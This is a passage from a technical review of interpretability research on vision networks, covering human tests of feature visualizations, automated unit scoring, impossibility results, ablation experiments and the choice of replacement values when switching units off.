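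The experiment involved 323 people recruited online and two experts, who together completed more than 12,000 trials. People were right about 68 percent of the time with optimized images and 60 percent of the time with no reference images. They were right 66 to 67 percent of the time when shown top photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. People did significantly better with each of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but the four kinds did not differ significantly from one another.

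The optimized images therefore raised accuracy here by about 8 percentage points, from 60% to 68%. If they gave away the answer in a share k of trials, and people otherwise did as well as they would have without them, then 0.60 + 0.40k = 0.68, so k = 0.2, or about one trial in five.

People can score 60 percent without reference images because ordinary assumptions work fairly well. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gives 63 percent, and so does always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet people shown the optimized images scored only about five points higher.

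People also agreed only moderately with each other. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and the averages for different pairings of conditions went no higher than 0.40. If two people who guess would agree half the time, a kappa of 0.40 means that they agreed on 70 percent of trials. Agreement was relatively low among people who saw only optimized images, so different people seem to have read the same pictures differently.

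Accuracy varied widely among the units, which the researchers sampled at random. It was at or just above chance for most, but a few were easy, including one that seemed to respond to something yellow and black. The low average therefore doesn't apply to every unit, and it can't refute a claim about a particular neuron that has its own supporting evidence.

The square covered about a sixth of a picture of the usual size, enough to hide a dog's eyes, snout and ears together, so the test can't easily distinguish a snout detector from a head detector. In some trials the two copies also had similar activations, so there was little difference for people to predict. People tended to do better when the difference was larger.

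Inexperience is a less convincing explanation, because the two experts, who had designed the task themselves, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Showing optimized images without photographs also doesn't seem to have mattered much, since adding photographs brought no improvement. But participants didn't get drawn stimuli or the unit's weights, and they typically spent 4 to 9 seconds on a trial. The experiment measures what people learn from a brief look, so it doesn't show what a researcher could learn by studying one neuron for weeks.

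### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Newer, larger networks might have been easier to interpret, because a network with more units might need less superposition and could give more features a unit of their own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task of choosing between two photographs. They covered 767 units in nine networks, which ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) to 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

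None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest. People scored around 80 percent on every network when they had photographs as references. Optimized images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both, and they tended to help less for more accurate classifiers.

That last result may mean that the units of newer networks are harder to understand, or that the images are worse because researchers had developed the method mostly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they couldn't revisit every choice. Optimized images gave significantly better results for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50. Static has less effect on such a network, which suggests that image quality is part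 of the problem. Photographs helped much more than optimized images even for the adversarially trained network.

A slightly harder version of the task raised a more serious doubt. Participants had been choosing between the photographs with the most extreme activations in the whole dataset, one strong and one weak. For two networks, the researchers then used photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, paired with correspondingly less extreme weak ones. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit unusually strongly, although in a collection of 1.2 million, about 12,000 others activate it more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell close to chance when they were optimized images.

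This would be unfair if the most extreme photographs activated a unit for one reason and slightly weaker ones for another. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate cluster of extreme activations and found a single smooth distribution. That makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a polysemantic neuron could respond to two things with overlapping strengths and still produce a smooth distribution. Even then, the optimized image would be a poor guide to much of the unit's firing.

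Among the experiments with people, this one gives the strongest evidence against naming units from images. Calling a unit a "wheel detector" suggests that a clear wheel will activate it more than a picture without one, not merely that its highest activation comes from a wheel. But the two networks tested were a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained like CLIP, and optimized images had already done fairly badly on both. The researchers did not run the harder task on InceptionV1.

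### Scoring units without people

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would have cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses an existing model that rates how similar two pictures look to people. For each of the two photographs, q, the program computes

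Δ(q) = (average similarity to the strongly activating references) − (average similarity to the weakly activating references)

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α × [Δ(strong photograph) − Δ(weak photograph)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. As an illustration, suppose Δ is 0.3 for the strong photograph and −0.1 for the weak one. With α = 5, p = σ(2), or about 0.88. If the two photographs resembled the references equally, p would be 0.5.

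Across individual units, the scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to pick the units it predicted would be easiest and hardest among those nobody had tested. In a test with 236 new people, the predictions held.

They then scored the readability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and InceptionV1 ranked first. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Most of the discoveries in this field come from InceptionV1, which is unusually readable, so success in naming its units is weak evidence that the same approach would work as well in other networks.

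A high score, however, means only that the photographs that strongly activate a unit look alike, not that anyone has understood the unit. Even the units of an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of them respond to color. In one network that the researchers followed through training, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data and then declined. They suggest that the network first learned simple detectors for colors and shapes and later replaced them with more complex ones.

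The main comparison used photographs as references, so it ranks networks by how readable their top photographs are, not their optimized images. A first exploratory test with the program also found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Since a single score can't show why a unit is hard to read, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures, including one for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and one for how many distinct themes they contain. Its user studies compare the measures with human judgments.

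### Do optimized images activate the same units as photographs?

The tests with people don't show whether people misread the pictures or the pictures themselves are at fault. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the pictures without human viewers by examining how InceptionV1 processes them. An image optimized for the output "cat" is supposed to explain how the network recognizes cats in photographs. If it does, the image and a photograph of a cat should activate many of the same units on the way to that output.

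They chose ten output categories at random and made ten optimized images for each. At every layer, they compared the activations produced by two pictures using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the activations rank from lowest to highest. They then put the results on a common scale:

similarity = (s_optimized − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same category, s_different is the average for photographs of different categories, and s_optimized is the average for a photograph and an optimized image of the same category. For an optimized image of a cat, a similarity of 1 means that the network processes it as it would another photograph of a cat, and 0 means that it is no closer to a cat photograph than a picture of a pizza is. If s_same were 0.30, s_different 0.20 and s_optimized 0.21, the similarity would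 be (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1.

The measured similarity was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The optimized images produced the right output, but mostly by activating different units in the layers before it.

Unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain the gap between optimized images and ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of them showing objects outside ImageNet's categories. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object in those datasets still resembled each other far more than optimized images resembled ordinary photographs.

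The check does penalize optimized images for correctly leaving out irrelevant backgrounds. Photographs of airplanes share blue skies as well as wings, and the shared sky raises s_same. An optimized image that leaves out the sky because it adds nothing to the airplane score will look less similar. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem, that an image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the check and still mislead if the unit detects only grass. But backgrounds are a less plausible explanation for low similarity in the middle layers, where many units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. A good airplane image ought to match airplane photographs there.

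The result applies to output units, which Geirhos and colleagues chose because it is known what each one should respond to. It doesn't show that the same gap exists for a curve detector in layer 3b, which has far fewer layers before it.

### What the extremes of a function can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of the method could remove the problem. They supposed that the optimization works perfectly and gives a person the images with the lowest and highest possible activations, along with both activation values. They then asked how well that person could predict the unit's activation f(x) for any other image x.

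One answer is available without any thought. Always predicting the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule D that turns the four items into predictions, and any function f in one of the families listed below, there is another function f′ in the same family with exactly the same four items, such that

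largest error of D on f′ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The families include all functions from images to activations between 0 and 1, all neural networks, networks trained in the usual way to minimize error on data, functions made of flat pieces, and functions that only increase.

Two functions can have the same visualization and still differ on other inputs. Suppose the input x runs from 0 to 1. The function f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1, while f₂ rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a visualization that returns those two points is the same for both. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction a person makes there from the visualization will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

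Even linear functions can have this problem if they have more than one input. Take g₁ = x₁ and g₂ = 1 − x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Both functions have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1), g₁ is 1 and g₂ is 0.

Geirhos and colleagues proved similar results for an easier question, whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Of the families they considered, only constant functions and linear functions of one input allow reliable predictions throughout, and no unit in an image classifier is nearly that simple. The easier question can also be answered if there is a known and sufficiently low limit on how fast the function can change.

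The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It doesn't imply that people must fail on the units that training produces, so it doesn't conflict with the 82 percent in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. A reader's usual way of interpreting images may happen to suit a unit, but the reader can't tell when it does from the extremes alone. It is still unknown whether ordinary training tends to produce well-behaved units. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer photographs, because its argument extends to top dataset examples.

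A small test of the theory gave mixed results. Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the optimization path turned at each step for 84 units. Units whose paths started out straighter tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of magnitude 0.36. A second measure, based on the whole path, showed no relationship with interpretability. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

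They also showed that someone with access to a network can build it so that its visualizations are unrelated to how it behaves on photographs.

### Units studied for months and units named at a glance

Olah's team could accept most of this without giving up its best-known findings. Geirhos and colleagues quote a warning from *Feature Visualization*: "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." In the studies of curve and high-low frequency detectors, the researchers also used drawn stimuli and read the weights, so they never relied on the images alone. The theorem assumes that a person knows only the extremes, but a tuning curve gives many of the values in between. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which researchers use feature visualization to explore rather than confirm, and always combine it with other methods.

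This is a good defense of the ten curve detectors and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors. But Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 neurons quite well, and published studies this detailed cover only a small part of them. Researchers named many of the rest from a few optimized images and the photographs that activated them most, and some larger claims depend on such names. For instance, the car circuit makes sense only if the three neurons that feed the car detector really respond to windows, car bodies and wheels.

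For these units, the human experiments are the best available guide to how much people can learn from a glance at the images. The 92 percent accuracy with photographs comes from choosing between two extreme photographs, which is much easier than finding the right name for a unit. Someone who thinks a unit detects dog heads and someone who thinks it detects fur will both choose a photograph of a spaniel over one of a teapot. Unit 4a:143 led to this kind of mistake, because its first image suggested a dog's head when fur was the better guess. Covering part of a photograph comes closer to separating the two names, but the images raised accuracy by only about 8 points on that test.

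Weights can support a unit's name even when nobody has studied the unit in detail. In the car circuit, for example, the weights match the layout of an upright car, which would be a coincidence if one of the names were badly wrong. This evidence is stronger when someone predicts the weights before looking at them, and it works only for units whose neighbors have reliable names.

A name given at a glance is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the unit's strongest activations. In a simple test, one person would write down the name, and another would use only that name to guess which of two photographs activates the unit more, when both activate it moderately. If the second person does no better than chance, the name describes the picture but doesn't predict how the unit responds to such photographs.

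### Finding planted faults

The experiments so far asked people to predict the activation of a single unit. People also hope to use visualizations to find faults in a whole network, and Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this use in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They retrained a ResNet-50 to have twelve known faults, one of which was a tendency to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. The trigger for each fault was an object in the scene, a small patch pasted onto the image, or a visual style applied to the whole picture.

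Nine groups of 100 people each saw images made with a different method, and another 100 people saw images from all nine methods. Each person tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

Casper and colleagues made some of the images by visualizing neurons inside the network. To choose the neurons, they doubled the activation of each one in the second-to-last layer, measured how much the score of the wrong category rose, and took the ten with the largest effect. This worked less well than visualizing the output for the wrong category directly. They suggest that a network usually recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that visualizing ten separate neurons adds a lot of irrelevant material.

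How useful the images were also depended on how they were made. Images built from spatial frequencies, as in *Feature Visualization*, were among the least useful, even for output units. For the same output units and faults, images drawn by a small pattern-generating network were among the most useful.

None of the nine methods helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the triggers based on style. Showing people all the images together worked best, though not by a significant margin. Casper and colleagues note that the test had only twelve faults and that multiple-choice answers may have affected the scores. They also note that networks learn planted faults unusually strongly, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

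An image that fails this test may still show something its unit responds to. If a "cicada" output also responds to forks, its strongest image may well show an insect. But someone who relied on that image to inspect the network would miss the response to forks.

### Attempts to make better images

Better methods might help if some of the trouble comes from poor images of newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that optimized images for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than real photographs. Their method, MACO, rules out this excess detail instead of penalizing it.

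Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks fall. Older methods let the program change both. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and searches only for the best phases:

maximize A(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})) over φ

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image and A is the unit's activation. The program also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step. If the average photograph has a magnitude of 10 for some broad wave and 1 for some fine one, the program can shift both waves but can't raise the fine one to 50 to fill the picture with static. Experiments on human vision guided the choice, since people recognize objects mainly from phase.

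MACO avoids the problem of learned image generators because it takes only the average strength of each wave from photographs. That average is still an assumption about what the image should look like. MACO could arrange the phases to gather fine detail on one side, as a high-low frequency detector would require. But if a unit responds most to fine gravel filling the whole picture, MACO can't show that texture at full strength. Fel and colleagues compared methods using scores that apply only to output categories, so the scores don't establish that MACO makes hidden units easier to name.

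Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report that MACO's images still contain repetitive patterns that are hard to read. Their program adjusts an image until its activations are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. It uses either photographs of a category or image patches that strongly activate a hidden unit, and matches the distribution for each channel in several layers.

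The program compares two lists of activations by matching them by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 9 and 1 at three positions in the new image, and 2, 4 and 8 in a photograph. The largest value, 9, should move toward 8, the middle value, 3, toward 4, and the smallest, 1, toward 2. The average squared difference is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, and the program changes the pixels to reduce it. This procedure discourages patterns repeated all over the image, because they produce too many high activations.

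Starting from photographs brings back the problem of things that merely occur together. If a unit detects beaks, its top photographs may also contain grass, and matching their activations would put grass in the image. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. The better that estimate is, the better the image separates what makes the unit fire from what only appears alongside it.

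Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL did better than earlier methods on several measures, including a study with human participants, and that it works on large networks and vision transformers. But a more natural-looking image can be easier to recognize without showing more accurately what makes the unit fire. The check by Geirhos and colleagues would be easy for VITAL to pass, because the method is designed to make the image's activations resemble those of photographs.

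The experiment that covered part of a photograph would be a harder test for MACO and VITAL. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image, so researchers can add a group for each method without repeating the earlier trials. Those groups would need to do clearly better than the 66 to 67 percent that people reached with other reference images.

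## What happens when units named from images are switched off?

The experiments in which people predicted activations don't show how a unit's firing affects the network's output. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in networks that classify scenes.

### Object detectors in scene classifiers

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network with AlexNet's design, trained on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms, bookstores and art galleries. The training labels named the place but not the objects in it. For each unit, paid online workers looked at the 60 pictures that activated it most, with only the areas it responded to left visible. They wrote down what the pictures had in common and marked the ones that didn't fit.

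Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. These names came from dataset examples, not optimized images.

Two results suggested that the network uses these objects. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it is (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also deleted objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedrooms, the bed was among the last things left in 87 percent of cases. The network therefore relies on beds to recognize bedrooms, but Zhou and colleagues didn't switch off any units, so the bed's influence might pass through units other than the ones the workers had labelled "bed".

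### Removing a scene's most important units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did switch units off. Their network, a VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and its last convolutional layer has 512 units. A program named the units by comparing each one's most active areas, the top 1 percent, with the output of another model that marks objects, parts, materials and colors in photographs:

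IoU = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these holds)

The score is the number of positions where a unit's activity and an object overlap, divided by the number that either covers. If a unit is active over 100 positions, an airplane covers 80 and the two overlap in 15, the score is 15/165, or about 9 percent. Unit 150, which was named "airplane", scored roughly that. Despite the low overlap, the unit's peak activation alone separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

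The researchers then set units to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. The four units whose removal most impaired its recognition of ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 categories (chance 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
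| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | no figure |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four units out of 512 thus account for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing on ski resorts. Removing twenty eliminates nearly all of that advantage but lowers the network's accuracy over all categories by less than one point. The pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units left 53.0 percent accuracy on that scene, and keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

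This is direct evidence for an output-side claim, but only part of it concerns the names. Bau and colleagues chose the units by the damage their removal caused and looked at the names afterward. Snow and mountains make sense for a ski resort, but people are good at finding sense in a list after the fact. A stricter test would choose units by name and predict which scenes the network would recognize less well without them. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and measured the damage on new ones, so units that looked important by luck would not have inflated the result.

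### Trees and doors in an image generator

In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues named the units before switching them off. In one layer of a generator trained to produce photographs of churches, they picked the 20 units that best matched trees and set them to zero. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

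They also forced 20 door units at chosen places to an activation that each unit exceeds only 1 percent of the time, which is high but not unnatural. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same activation produced almost no doors. So the door units contribute to drawing a door, but later layers determine whether one appears.

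In a generator, units fire before the picture is produced, so trees in the picture can't be what makes a "tree unit" fire. The unit's name is initially based on a correlation between its activation and the trees that appear later, and the experiment shows that this correlation is at least partly causal. Almost half of the tree area remained, though, so other units must also produce trees.

### Why the average hid the damage

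Two years before the ski-resort experiment, a dispute had arisen over whether such units matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one category are more important than the rest. They measured this preference as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favorite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0.

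Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time in three networks and measured how much the error rose over the whole test set. In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in error (a correlation of 0.095). In a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, silencing more selective units tended to raise the error less (a correlation of −0.428). In a 50-layer ImageNet network, silencing highly selective units did no more harm than silencing others. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for a unit's optimal input, as in activation maximization, may be misleading.

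Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test on AlexNet and ResNet-18. They too found that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy and that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts the size of that change. But removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular categories. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of place only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

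When every category has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the category accuracies. If switching off a unit lowers accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and doesn't change accuracy on the other 364 categories, the average drops by 50/365, or 0.14 points. An experimenter who looks only at the average may conclude that the unit does nothing.

One objection to this reply is that the largest of 365 changes will often look impressive even if the unit has no special role. To test this, the 2018 team mixed the layer's units into an equal number of random combinations and erased one combination at a time. The worst-hit category was damaged less than when they erased a real unit, so picking the largest change doesn't fully explain the concentrated damage.

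They also tested whether what a unit responds to predicts which category its removal harms most. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet and applied it to units from two others. Using only how well a unit matched each of a long list of visual concepts, the classifier predicted the worst-hit category correctly 38.67 percent of the time. Picking one of the 365 categories at random would succeed about 0.3 percent of the time. Of all these results, this one comes closest to showing that what a unit responds to carries information about how it affects the network's output, although the classifier was wrong for most units.

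Both sides' measurements stand, since a unit can be essential for recognizing waterfalls but have little effect on average accuracy. The conclusion Morcos and colleagues drew about optimal inputs went further than their data, as they partly acknowledged, because they had measured selectivity for categories, not for features. A curve detector would have low selectivity by their formula because curves appear in photographs of almost everything, yet removing it might slightly reduce accuracy in many categories. Most of the negative correlation in their ten-category network came from early layers, where such general-purpose units are found.

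*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some individual units matter to most categories, some to a few and some to none. In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023), removing one unit that responds to mashed avocado cut accuracy on the "guacamole" category by 84 percent.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that attractive pictures give researchers a feeling of understanding whether or not the pictures accurately reflect the network. They recommend making claims that a possible result would contradict, and they show how to strengthen such a claim step by step.

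The claim that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network is too vague for any result to refute. The prediction that such neurons should exist if feature selectivity matters could fail, but finding them proves little, because they might exist without mattering. Predicting that their removal should lower accuracy is better because it concerns cause and effect. A stronger version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images that contain round objects, and that the loss should be larger the more selective the neuron is. A rival hypothesis is that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case erasing a curve direction spread over many neurons should do more damage than removing single ones.

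Such a test in InceptionV1 could use Gorton's autoencoder features as the combinations and the ten curve detectors as the single neurons, but a search found no published result. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier work on generators by Bau and colleagues, *GAN Dissection* (2018), as a good example of a strong claim, because it made trees disappear by switching off tree units. Showing only that those units are active when trees appear would have been much weaker evidence.

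They also point out that even careful ablation shows only whether this network uses a unit, not whether a network needs such a unit to do the task, because the other weights were all trained with the unit present. A network can depend on its waterfall unit even though another network could recognize waterfalls without one. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they therefore penalized selectivity for categories during training. The networks largely managed without it, and some performed better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that such units do seem important in the first rounds of training.

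### A game-playing agent that misses buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that largely meets the standard for a strong claim. They trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. The network uses a single small picture of the screen to estimate its chance of success and choose the next move.

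Ordinary feature visualization failed here, producing only featureless clouds of color beyond the first layer. Changing the random shifts, the penalties and the objective didn't help. The researchers suspect that the game is visually so simple that the network can recognize objects from a few telltale pixels. Such shortcuts work on real game screens but give unpredictable results on the arbitrary images that optimization explores.

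So they used pieces of real screens instead. They recorded a few thousand moments of play and calculated how much each activation in the third convolutional layer raised or lowered the estimated chance of success. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, the method that Schubert and colleagues applied to weights, to reduce these contributions to a few directions, each a weighted combination of channels. For each direction, they displayed the patches of screen that activated it most. The patches for one direction showed buzzsaws, and those for another showed enemies moving left. Unlike ordinary feature visualization, this method starts from contributions to an output, so it favors features that affect that output.

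To make the agent blind to a feature with direction v, they edited the next layer's weights so that they ignored that direction. This has the same effect as replacing the activations a with

a − (a · v / v · v) v

For example, if v = (1, 0) and a = (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). The real directions were close to single channels, so each edit nearly disconnected one channel. The researchers then had each version play 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit when it failed.

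| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Failures caused by buzzsaws rose about 34-fold and those caused by left-moving enemies about 29-fold, while most other failures barely changed. However, right-moving enemies caused eight times as many failures after the second edit. Enemies can turn around, so the agent may have overlooked some that were moving left and collided with them after they turned. It may also have lost some ability to see enemies moving right.

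The last row is a control that shows how often the network fails when it cannot see buzzsaws at all. The edit produced (12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37), or about 39 percent, of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws cause. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50 percent before it damaged other abilities. The result supports the name "buzzsaw" for the feature, but Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network also has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

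### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on vision models mostly removes groups of units, usually ones found by a program. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing the circuits that a program had found for visual concepts lowered the accuracy of vision transformers by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for removing the same number of random nodes.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports tests of whether units that prefer faces are necessary and sufficient for the model to report a face. Suppressing the 10 percent of units that most preferred faces specifically impaired face recognition. Driving 15 percent of the face units toward "face" made the model report a face for nearly every image.

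*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each channel's activity and uses these images to choose which channels to remove. The researchers ranked the channels by how much of each reconstruction fell on the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. They then removed channels in that order for every test photograph of the breed. With 70 percent of the channels removed, the class probability was 0.61 if the tail channels went first, 0.83 in random order and 0.88 if the tail channels went last. A ranking made from one photograph thus predicted which channels matter for other Birmans. This doesn't show that those channels detect tails. Repeating the test on photographs with the tail out of view would help settle that.

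A unit's responses can also be a bad guide to its function. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) looked for activity patterns in a vision transformer that correlate with a category. In the deeper half of the network, removing the pattern most correlated with a category harmed recognition of other categories more than recognition of that category.

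### When removing a unit changes nothing

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that suppressing any one of eight selected features, even everywhere in the image, never changed which aircraft the network predicted. The score of the correct class did fall slightly, and fell more for one of the features, which suggests that the features have some effect but the evidence is spread over many of them.

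InceptionV1's curve detectors would be especially prone to showing no effect when one unit is switched off, because neighboring units respond to overlapping orientations. Suppose ten units sit 36 degrees apart, and each responds with 1 at its best orientation, 0.5 at 36 degrees away and 0 at 72. A curve at one unit's best orientation produces 1 from that unit and 0.5 from each neighbor, for a total of 2. Removing the best unit leaves 1. If a later unit needs a total of 0.8 to register a curve, it still registers this one. Removing the two neighbors as well brings the total to 0, and the later unit no longer registers the curve.

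In this example, the neighbors' responses were already sufficient before the removal and don't increase after it. A sensible experiment would therefore remove the units one at a time, then in adjacent groups, then all ten together with the double curve detectors. It would measure accuracy on categories with many round objects instead of overall accuracy. If even the last removal changed nothing, there would be reason to doubt that the network relies on these units.

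The damage from removing a single unit also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, randomly silencing half the channels of its last convolutional layer at each step. Its overall accuracy was only 2 percent lower than usual, but the information about categories had spread over many units, and removing one unit from that layer did far less damage to any single category.

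Other parts of a network can also change their behavior after a removal. In language models, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes later layers that compensate when an earlier one is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some later components always oppose the earlier one, and that removing it releases them rather than switching on anything new.

Inhibition could have a similar effect in a vision network. In the toy dog-head circuit, the final signal is max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L). If the evidence is 0.6 for a right-facing head (R) and 0.4 for a left-facing one (L), the signal is 0.2. Removing the right-facing detector sets R to 0 and raises the signal to 0.4, even though that detector had the stronger evidence. An experimenter who looked only at the final signal would conclude that the right-facing detector works against recognizing dogs, when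 in fact both detectors respond to dog heads and inhibit each other.

### What to put in the unit's place

Switching off a unit usually means setting its activation to zero, which isn't always neutral. If a unit's activation stays between 4 and 6 on every image, later layers are trained only on values in that range. Setting it to 0 gives them a value outside that range, and accuracy may collapse even though the unit carried almost no information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns of this problem in language models and replaces activations with their average instead.

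For many vision units, though, zero is the normal activation. Curve detector 3b:379 is inactive in 89 percent of cases. If such a unit had an activation of 100 in the other 11 percent, its average would be 11, and holding it there would signal a faint curve at every position in every image. This may explain why Morcos and colleagues found that, in their ten-category convolutional networks, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the reverse for a language model. Whether to use zero or the average depends on which values the unit normally takes.

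A third option, called resample ablation or activation patching, replaces the unit's activation with the one it has on another input. *The Hydra Effect* calls this "probably the most principled" choice, because each replacement is a value that really occurs. It also allows a more exact test, because it removes only the information that differs between the two inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes. To test whether curves help InceptionV1 recognize a clock, a researcher could edit a photograph of a round clock to make its rim octagonal, then copy the curve detectors' activations from the edited picture into the network's run on the original. The dial, hands and background are the same in both, so any change in the output would come from what the curve detectors register about the rim. Rajaram and colleagues also used this method when they patched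 activations from a banana image into InceptionV1's car circuit, though a banana differs from a car in almost every respect.

Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale. Let a unit's activation be a on one input and a′ on a partner input that differs in the property under study. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

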